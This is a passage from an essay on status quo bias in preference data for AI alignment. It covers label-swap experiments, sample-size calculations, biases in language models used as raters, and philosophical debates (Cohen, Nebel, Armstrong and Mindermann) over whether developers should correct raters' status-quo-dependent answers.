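In ordinary preference data, raters usually have a status quo in mind that the task doesn't state. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an open PRISM question that asked people to imagine instructing a language model how to behave, and to describe the traits it should have and anything they didn't want to see. The question didn't mention what current models do.

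Leaving this out avoids pointing people towards current behaviour, but they still draw on their own experience. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the answers probably reflect what people had recently seen in the media and how familiar they were with AI. Some people wanted guardrails and others rejected them, but whether someone wants more or fewer depends on how many they think there are now. For example, someone used to an assistant that gives 20 warnings per 100 requests might ask for fewer, while someone used to 3 might ask for more, even if both would be happiest with 10. These two people would look like opponents in the data, but also asking them for a number would show that they agree.

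OpenAI's 2025 survey included an answer from GPT-4o for each prompt, but the rankings alone can't show whether its answers ranked higher or lower because it was the current model. A rough check would be to compare the rankings from daily ChatGPT users with those from people who had never used it. If daily users ranked GPT-4o's answers higher, familiarity or attachment might be the reason. But people who like that style of answer are also more likely to become daily users, so only an experiment could separate the two explanations.

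People who run public surveys on AI behaviour should publish exactly what they told participants about current models, including any examples, and ask participants what they believed about those models. An agreement rate of 80% with a developer's existing rules is easier to interpret if we know how many participants knew those rules were already in place.

Preference datasets could record the same information. Li and colleagues collected plenty of detail about their raters, including age, politics, education, personal values and experience of abuse online. They also labelled each request with the kinds of harm and values involved. These fields don't include which practice is current or what raters thought assistants already did, so nobody can use them to test for status quo dependence. For any item that involves an existing practice, it would help to store:

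- which option the text described as current, if any
- what would happen if nobody acted
- which answer the form had pre-selected, and the order of the answers
- what the rater believed current assistants do, recorded after the rating so that the question can't influence it

The last field is useful even without an experiment. If raters disagree about what is current, a developer can check whether each group tends to prefer whatever it believes is current. That pattern would be a reason to run a label swap, but it wouldn't prove an effect, because raters may also assume that assistants already do what the raters themselves consider sensible.

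### When language models do the rating

Developers increasingly use language models as raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, for example, Ali, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score their trained models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness, after finding that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Such agreement is a useful check on quality but a poor check for status quo bias, because people and the model will also agree if both favour current practice.

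A label swap is easier to run on a model than on a person, because the model can answer each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of an earlier answer to stay consistent with. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models with a label swap, as one of 30 tests of different biases. Each model played a manager choosing between two options, in 200 management scenarios with five variants each. The researchers reversed the order of the answers in a random half of the tests.

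Models answered on a seven-point scale. In the form that most of the 30 tests used, the score is

score = (first answer − second answer) / the larger of the two answers

with the sign set so that a positive score means the bias found in people. Suppose higher numbers mean a stronger preference for option A. A model that answers 5 when A is current and 3 when B is current scores (5 − 3)/5, or 0.4. A model that always answers 5 scores zero, however much it likes A. One drawback is that the same two-point change counts for more at the low end of the scale: moving from 3 to 1 scores 0.67, while moving from 7 to 5 scores 0.29. Reporting the change in points would avoid this.

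Most of the 30 biases appeared in the same direction as in people, but for status quo bias the models leaned strongly towards change on average. Malberg and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps a story about a manager facing a decision implies that something needs to change, or perhaps training had taught the models to offer improvements. A developer who replaced human raters with these models might have replaced a bias towards the status quo with a bias against it. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which developers have long since superseded, so today's models need to be tested to see whether they lean the same way.

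Reluctance to act can have the opposite effect. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the published version of the comparison between people and models on moral dilemmas mentioned earlier. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models consistently favoured inaction over action and tended to answer "no".

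These two tendencies are easy to confuse. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. If the question is whether to leave the call and help, "no" means staying on the call. If it is whether to stay on the call rather than help, "no" means helping. Suppose a model chooses to stay 80% of the time with the first wording and 50% with the second. It chooses to stay 65% of the time on average, and the 30-point gap comes from the wording, perhaps from a tendency to answer "no". As Huang showed, the gap could also combine several effects, such as that of each answer's position.

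The 65% isn't yet evidence of omission bias, because staying on the call may sometimes be right. Staying is also both what the person is already doing and what happens if they do nothing, so this example can't separate reluctance to act from attachment to the current state. In a further version, the call could be about to end by itself unless the person extends it.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that the way earlier studies presented the options had confounded those studies' results. A label swap on a model therefore needs a comparison with harmless rewording.

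Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, included such a comparison. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to favour the option that a model had not chosen, while trying to keep the facts the same. On average, 28.6% of decisions flipped. The researchers also paraphrased the dilemmas without trying to favour either side. These are the ranges for the three small models in their main comparison:

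| Type of rewriting | Decisions that flipped | Flipped after a plain paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasising values that favour the other option | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Describing the other option's effects as immediate | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Describing the other option more vividly | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid writing had no more effect than a plain paraphrase, so a study without the last column might have reported its effect as a bias. The first row may overstate the effect of wording alone, because one of the rewrites turned a post with harmful ideology into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which arguably describes a different post.

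Hwang and colleagues also found that simple remedies, such as adding instructions to the prompt, did not reduce the models' sensitivity and sometimes increased it. Telling a model to ignore which option is current might not work either, so a developer who adds this instruction should repeat the label swap afterward.

To learn how a model treats current practices in general, a developer needs a large sample of different questions, as Malberg and colleagues had. Asking a thousand copies of the model the same question mostly shows how it answers that question.

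### A protocol for human raters

Suppose a developer wants to test its ratings of answers about AI behaviour and public policy. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Select the items before looking at any ratings.** The test only makes sense for items with a status quo, such as how often an assistant should warn users or whether employers may read staff messages. Greetings and arithmetic don't qualify, though a few can serve as controls on which a label should have no effect. Choosing the rest at random from suitable items lets the developer generalise to the whole dataset.

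2. **Assign status labels at random.** Two groups see opposite labels but the same evidence about both options. A third group with no label is optional but useful, because it resembles ordinary rating work.

3. **Repeat some unlabelled items exactly.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that it takes 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency. Someone who answers a ten-question public survey can't provide that many, so there the repeats only show how noisy the group is.

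4. **Add pairs of reversal questions.** Each rater answers both questions in a pair, in random order and with unrelated items in between.

5. **Ask a random half of the raters for written reasons.** Having to explain an answer may change it, and comparing the two halves will reveal whether it did. Someone who doesn't know which label each rater saw should then sort the reasons into categories, such as the cost of switching, evidence from experience, or a promise to users.

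6. **Fix the analysis in advance.** The developer writes down the main comparison, the rules for excluding careless raters, the size of shift that would matter and what it will do with items that show one. Otherwise it could try several exclusion rules and keep whichever gives the most convenient answer.

Repeating items is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which five raters each score 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. Swapping labels adds almost nothing to the cost if each rater sees only one version of each item, because the developer only changes the wording of items it would have paid raters to score anyway.

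If a tenth of the five raters' ratings carried labels, the developer would have about 500 ratings per version, enough to detect an average shift of roughly 9 points. But the developer would learn little about people in general, because another five raters might respond differently to the labels.

### How many people does a label swap need?

For a choice between two options, a good approximation is

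people needed per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who choose an option to begin with and d is the shift to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the label has no effect. The 0.84 gives 80% *power*, which means that if the shift really is as large as d, the survey will detect it four times out of five.

Detecting a 10-point shift from 50% takes about 390 people per version, and detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,570. Halving the shift quadruples the number of people needed. Many of the experiments on status quo bias had 20 to 50 people per version, enough to detect only very large effects.

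Careless answers further increase the number of people needed. If a fifth of the raters choose at random, a 10-point shift among the others becomes an 8-point shift overall, and detecting it takes about 610 people per version. The repeated items also give the developer an idea of how much carelessness to allow for.

Testing many items separately also takes more people. With 20 items and no real effects, a 5% false alarm rate would produce one false alarm on average. The developer could lower the rate to 0.25% for each item, but would then need about 750 people per version to detect a 10-point shift. Testing the average shift across all the items first requires less data. About 390 answers per version would be enough if the answers were independent, but several answers from one person usually aren't, so the developer should collect more. The average also won't identify which items are responsible.

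Comparing groups requires even more respondents. To find out whether a label shifts daily users' answers by 10 points more than non-users' answers, a developer needs about 780 people in each of four groups. A survey of 1,000 people can therefore give a fair estimate of a moderate shift in one question, but it will rarely show who is most affected.

### What to do with the items that show a shift

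Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 70% of people choose few warnings when few warnings are the status quo, but only 45% do when many warnings are. The developer may not know whether this dependence on the status quo is a mistake, but it still has to decide what to do with the data.

One option is to reword the question so that switching costs have less influence on the answers. A more thorough approach is to ask about results rather than policies. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) did this for the allocation of donated hearts. People compared hypothetical outcomes of a whole system instead of choosing which patient should come first. The outcomes differed on goals such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and fairness. About 40 comparisons per person were enough to estimate how much weight each goal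 deserved.

They then used the weights to score actual policies. The current US policy achieved 66% of what the best possible policy could have achieved with hindsight, and a policy designed around the weights achieved 95%. This shows how a developer can evaluate existing practice without telling people which option it is, though it doesn't show that anyone was biased towards the current policy. For warnings, people could compare outcomes such as "2 users in 10,000 miss a serious danger, and the average user reads 10 warnings a week".

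Rewording can discard real values, though. Someone may care about keeping a promise to users or about who makes the decision, and neither appears in a list of outcomes. A developer could also keep rewording a question until raters give the answer it wanted. To guard against this, the developer should choose the new wording for stated reasons and test that wording once on new raters.

A second option is to **report both versions**, for example as "70% or 45%, depending on which setting is described as current". This is more honest than reporting a single figure, and it discards no data. It works well for a public survey, but a reward model needs a definite training target. If the developer trains on both versions with the labels included, the model may learn to favour whichever option a user describes as current. If the developer deletes the labels and pools the answers, the model learns the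 57.5% average, which still includes the people who followed the label.

The developer could also go back to respondents and **ask for reasons**. This can uncover something the survey missed, such as a group of users who rely on the present warnings. But Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people readily defend choices they never made, and discarding preferences without a good explanation would favour people who explain themselves well. Reasons are therefore more useful for improving the next version of the question than for deciding whose answers count.

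The remaining option is to give the affected data less weight in training or to remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues propose this for inconsistent raters and for items that are sensitive to wording, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether it produces better reward models. In their data, the more consistent half of raters scored harm about 13 points higher than the other half, so removing the less consistent half would make the dataset stricter about harm as well as less noisy.

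Down-weighting people who switch answers after a label swap is especially risky, even if everyone answered both versions. In the earlier example, 35% switched when the label changed and 10% switched when nothing did, so up to 10 of every 35 people down-weighted may not have been responding to the label. Others may have had a sound reason to switch.

Ali and colleagues trained models on the same human ratings but handled disagreement among raters in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict did. Lower toxicity doesn't prove that a model better reflects its raters' values, but treating disagreement as noise is clearly more than a technical choice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point about biases. Many mental shortcuts serve people well, so deciding which ones a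 model should keep is partly an ethical question.

Removing *items* has a less obvious drawback. Suppose the developer drops every question about warnings because the answers depended on the status quo. Unless the model generalises from other items, the remaining data won't train it to give more warnings or fewer. The fine-tuning objective also keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, so the model will probably keep giving about as many warnings as before, even though the developer has removed a possible bias towards current practice from the data.

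## When favouring the status quo is justified

What a developer should do with answers that depend on the status quo turns partly on whether people were wrong to change them. In the label swap on safety warnings, 70% of people chose few warnings when few was current, and 45% did when many was. Getting from that shift to a charge of bias takes three steps:

1. The judgment changes with what is current.
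2. What is current is irrelevant to the question asked.
3. So the judgment is mistaken.

A well-run label swap can show, at least on average, that labelling an option as the status quo changes people's judgments, but it can't show whether the label is relevant, because that depends on what counts as a good reason.

Experiments can still narrow the second step. For example, giving both settings the same test record removes one possible reason for favouring the current one. But experimenters can only remove reasons that somebody has thought of, and they can't show that the remaining reasons are bad. If a respondent says that users have built habits around the current setting, surveying more people won't settle whether that is a good reason to keep it.

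The third step is also weaker than it looks. If the label is irrelevant, both versions of the question have the same correct answer, so someone who says few warnings are better in one version and many are better in the other is wrong at least once. Swapping the labels doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the two settings are equally good, someone who has to pick one may as well pick the current one, and is mistaken only if they also claim it is better.

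### Can people's own preferences show that they are biased?

For the second step, Nebel uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two kinds of theory about reasons. On *objective* theories, reasons to prefer something come from its features. For example, the painfulness of an injury is a reason to avoid it. On *subjective* theories, a person only has reason to prefer something if doing so helps satisfy their other preferences. Subjective theories are important in economics, but economists also tend to regard status quo bias as irrational, and Nebel argues that these two positions conflict.

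Subjective theories can discount preferences that a person would give up if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Nebel grants that this works in some cases, such as when someone stays in a badly paid job because they don't know what else is available. But economists have found status quo bias even where people seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the current option, so more information wouldn't obviously change those choices.

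A subjectivist could instead ask what people would prefer if they didn't know which option was current. This would remove their status quo bias, but Nebel objects that it assumes the status quo is irrelevant without showing it. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device when he asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own natural talents. He recognised that calling talents morally irrelevant was itself a moral claim. Similarly, a developer who deletes the word "current" from a questionnaire may get useful answers, but has decided in advance that the label shouldn't count.

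Another charge is that favouring the status quo is arbitrary. Parfit imagined a person who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would accept hours of agony next Tuesday to avoid five minutes of slight pain on another day. That seems irrational, but Nebel denies that preferring what exists now is equally arbitrary. "Now" depends on when someone is speaking, just as "me" depends on who is speaking, and it seems rational to prefer an outcome because it is better for me.

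Nebel then imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. The signs would change by magic, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. This seems to be because nothing about driving on the left makes it worth keeping for its own sake. The explanation isn't that the original choice was arbitrary, since today's preference for the left would be no more rational if the first legislators had chosen it out of superstition. A subjective theory can't appeal to the idea that something is worth keeping for its own sake.

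A person may believe that the label shouldn't affect their answer and then discover that it did. A subjectivist still seems able to call that a mistake, because the person has broken their own standard. This applies only to people who hold that standard, so a developer would have to ask people whether they do.

### Cohen's defence of existing value

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, draws on Cohen to explain why status quo bias can look like a simple error on an objective theory, since existing doesn't make a thing good, and yet be defensible. Nebel quotes Cohen's example of a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person wrongly treats the statue as only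 a container for beauty.

In the biblical story of Job, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Even if the new family is just as good, Job has reason to wish the first one had survived.

Cohen's principle can produce status quo dependence without any error. Suppose a rater compares two AI answers about whether a town should demolish its library to build a new one. On an invented scale, the old library is worth 50 points and the new one would be worth 53. The rater thinks an existing library deserves some loyalty, and would

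replace it only if (value of the new library − value of the existing one) > 5

The rater keeps the old library, but would keep the 53-point library instead if the town already had that one. A label swap would detect this change, even though the rater follows the same rule in both cases. The rater's preference for the existing library is also limited, because they would choose a library worth 70 points whichever of the two the town already had.

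The same reasoning is one possible answer to the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence might say that either change would damage valuable ways of life that exist now. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, since the reasons for raising intelligence may be stronger.

Cohen never set a number equivalent to the 5 in the library rule. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen warning readers not to expect an account of how much this reason should weigh against others. This gap is serious because anyone who sets the number high enough can defend almost every valuable thing that exists.

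The principle gives little reason to keep the current rate of 10 safety warnings, which nobody has reason to cherish. Nebel similarly thinks the original Coca-Cola is not valuable for its own sake, though some Americans may have seen it as part of their culture. An assistant's familiar way of talking might be a borderline case.

### Objections to Cohen

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* points out that status quo bias would give us conservative intuitions even if conservatism were false. The experiments lend this debunking argument some support. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students favoured the current split of a safety budget, which they are very unlikely to have cherished. But the argument only weakens the intuitions as evidence without showing that they are wrong, and few people would change their minds about Job after reading about status quo bias.

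Nebel's later paper raises more specific problems. A sandcastle is an existing thing of value, but we have no reason to preserve it for as long as possible. Nor do we have reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when we could have a slightly better one. Cohen's principle also has trouble with restoration. One of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving was All Souls College, Oxford. Nebel imagines that it becomes a Christian rock label, among other changes, and can immediately change back. The principle gives some reason to keep the college in its changed form and no reason to restore it, whereas a conservative would surely want the opposite.

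Other philosophers have tried to keep the intuition but explain it differently. Samuel Scheffler argues that we have reason to preserve a thing because people value it. Nebel bases the reason on what is good for the thing itself, which may be a person, a friendship or an ecosystem. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the pain of breaking an attachment, and notes that people become attached to fairly neutral things as well as valuable ones. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain features of a thing directly justify conserving it, without any need to defend status quo bias.

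The right survey questions depend on which account is correct. On Quigley's account, any attachment users had to 10 warnings would carry some weight, so the developer needs to know how many users are attached and how much they would mind a change. On Nebel's account, respondents' feelings matter less than whether the thing itself is worth caring about.

Many existing things are bad, and none of these philosophers wants to protect everything that exists. Nebel observes that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but that this gives nobody a reason to preserve it. Mixed cases are harder, such as Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Nebel believes that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving what is valuable, even if we then have reason to regret the loss. Nebel also warns that people may use conservatism to rationalise preferences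 they hold for other reasons. For example, a manager who wants to keep reading staff messages could defend the practice as part of the company's culture.

Someone who accepts Cohen's principle still has to identify the valuable thing that a change would destroy. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) built the best case against enhancement they could from Cohen's remarks. They concluded that this reasoning does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement, and that it may even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human features.

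### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

Some status quo dependence may express a value and some may be a mistake, and a developer would like to use people's answers to tell which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

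They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, records how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the behaviour, then

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R. But for any values whatsoever, there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. Three extreme accounts fit everybody:

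| What the person values | How they choose |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly what they do, and nothing else | They always pick what they value most |
| The opposite of what they do | They always pick what they value least |
| Nothing | They act as they do regardless of values |

All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't rule any of them out.

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any reasonable programming language, the three extreme accounts are among the simplest that fit, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account also has to include which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant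 numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic account to be longer, though they argue for this only informally. They did prove that reversing both parts of any account gives one with the opposite values and about the same length.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the result, notes that if two theories in physics always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one people use. This kind of tie matters a great deal with values, because an AI that served the opposite of someone's values would work against that person.

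People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They can do this because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann's paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs can't come from observation alone, but the paper doesn't conclude that values are unknowable.

Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, give identical answers in a label swap. Each chooses few warnings when that option is labelled current, and many warnings when that one is. Ana has thought about it and believes that a settled arrangement deserves some respect unless the alternative is clearly better. Ben is in a hurry and clicks whichever option is labelled current. If he read the descriptions, he would always prefer few warnings.

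A developer who removes the label's effect from Ana's answers deletes something she values, but leaving it in Ben's answers records a view he doesn't hold. Doing nothing treats the effect as a real preference in both cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that RLHF usually treats people as choosing what they value most, apart from random slips. Ben's slips aren't random, because they follow the label, so a reward model will treat them as part of what he values.

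Ana and Ben would behave differently from each other in other situations. If the alternative were far better than the current setting, Ana would switch and Ben wouldn't notice. If both had to summarise the two settings before choosing, Ben's answers would probably change and Ana's wouldn't. These tests are worth running, but to interpret them the developer must assume that Ben's careful answers are closer to his values than his hurried ones. That assumption is normative, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

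Evidence about how people reach their answers also requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. Knowing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob would help an observer tell which explanation is right, but only if the observer has interpreted her thoughts correctly.

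### Should the developer correct people's answers?

Several recent papers argue against training AI to copy the preferences people express. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point to practices that survive because people have adapted to them. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections is common. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan see such attitudes as a rational response to bad institutions, and fear that an AI trained on them would help keep those institutions going. The bribery figure is better evidence for this argument, because the figure on personal connections measures how common people think the practice is, not whether they approve of it.

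Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that people are better at agreeing on rules for rational choice than at following them. Most people accept that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Yet they often break this rule when they face many options, usually because they have lost track, so an AI that copied these violations would be copying an oversight. Rodemann and colleagues would rather set such rules in advance, for example by adding the preferences that follow from a person's earlier answers.

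They also describe a comparison of two ways of generating text from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. One method produced text that was statistically closer to human writing, but human evaluators preferred the other method's text for coherence by 66% to 34%. Imitating people more closely therefore produced text that people themselves judged to be worse. This supports trusting people's evaluations over their habits, but it doesn't support replacing those evaluations with rules, because the evidence that one method was better came from the evaluators.

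Correction also has practical support. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports that adjusting for biased feedback improved reward learning even with an imperfect method for detecting bias.

The best reply is that these arguments depend on a standard that people share or can check independently, and "ignore what is current" is not such a standard. Someone who reflects on Cohen's statue may reject that rule. Ana can also satisfy Rodemann and colleagues' rule within each version of a survey, so enforcing it wouldn't change her dependence on the status quo. Kazeev and Phan only want to set a minimum of accuracy, competence, honesty and respect for the rule of law. They leave other trade-offs, such as growth versus conservation, to people. On their view, a developer should remove the label's effect from answers about whether reading staff messages catches leaks, because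 that is a question of fact. The developer would have much less reason to remove it from answers about whether to keep an old library.

However, a developer can't avoid the problem by promising to respect people's answers, because people gave two sets of answers, and choosing one wording of the survey means choosing between them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about preferences in general, which exist at several levels with no obvious rule for which level has authority. And if Ghafouri and colleagues are right that many ratings express no real preference, treating Ben's click as his opinion doesn't respect him.

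Some people defend copying preferences on democratic grounds. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators the budget happened to cover. The second point is a good objection to using ordinary preference data, but a much weaker one to using a representative public survey, because a developer who adjusts the survey results overrules a fair sample of the public.

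Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead aligning AI with standards that everyone affected negotiates for each role it plays, such as that of a good assistant. People would then have to argue for the number of warnings they want, which should expose answers like Ben's. But negotiators can favour existing standards too, so a developer would still need to test for this.

A developer who suspects bias could also show respondents both versions and ask again, so that they can correct their own answers. The developer then doesn't have to calculate what Ben would have said, and Ana gets a chance to defend her answer.

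### A bias for novelty

People can also favour an option because it is new. If they have no good reason to, this is the opposite of status quo bias, and a developer who looks only for status quo bias could miss it or make it worse. The progress bias that Hofmann describes is closely related. The language models that Malberg and colleagues tested leaned towards change on average.

The same tests can detect a bias against the status quo. In a label swap, the shift would be negative. If 45% choose few warnings when that is the current policy and 57% do when many warnings is the current policy, being current lowers an option's support by 12 percentage points. People with this bias might also call both 5 and 15 warnings better than the current 10, or rate reading staff messages more highly as a proposal than as an existing practice.

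None of these results shows whether people are drawn to novelty or dislike the current option. To find out, a developer could tell some people that the alternative is new, and tell others that assistants used it until an accidental update replaced it. If the second group wants the alternative as much as the first does, people are probably dissatisfied with the current option. If only the first group wants it, novelty is a better explanation.

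Kazeev and Phan cite research which found that false stories spread farther and faster online than true ones because people shared them for their novelty. Sharing a story is different from judging it to be good, so this is only weak evidence that novelty affects ratings. People can also favour change for reasons other than novelty. They notice the faults of an assistant they use every day but stop noticing its benefits, and they don't yet know the alternative's faults.

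Anyone who calls a preference for the new a bias needs to make the same three-step argument. Trying a new setting can produce information that improves later decisions, which is a good reason to prefer it for a while, but not a reason to say it is already better for users.

### What further evidence would help?

Stated reasons are most useful when the developer can test them. If Ana says users have built habits around the current setting, the developer can ask her about users who joined yesterday. If she still favours the current setting for them, something else is affecting her answer. Given Wu's experiment with swapped answers, this seems safer than accepting her explanation untested.

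The developer can also show people their answers to both versions and ask, "For this question, should it matter which setting is current?" Ben might reply that he hadn't noticed the label and wants few warnings, while Ana might say that it should matter and explain why. But people's views about their own values are easy to influence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values, and another in which hearing an argument for one answer changed some people's minds about what was rational. The developer could therefore show everyone the case for ignoring the label and the case for respecting existing arrangements, but reverse the order for half of them. If their replies mostly depend on the order, the developer hasn't found a settled view.

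Asking again after a few weeks would help with this. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the consistency of a person's attitude as a sign of how strong the underlying preference is, and *Constructive Alignment* warns that a snapshot may misrepresent longer-term commitments. Consistency isn't enough by itself, since Ben may be in a hurry every time. It means more if Ana gives the same reasons again and still thinks the label should matter.

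Ana could pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Nebel discusses the economist Amartya Sen's examples of oppressed people, such as a dominated housewife, who adapt their preferences to cope and may come to prefer their subjugation. Someone could hold such a preference for decades and defend it sincerely. Nebel explains that the preference is still flawed because being dominated gives them reasons to want something else, whatever they now prefer. Similarly, staff whose employer has read their messages for 30 years might approve of the practice whenever asked. The developer would then have good evidence of what they value, but would still have to work out whether the practice wrongs them.
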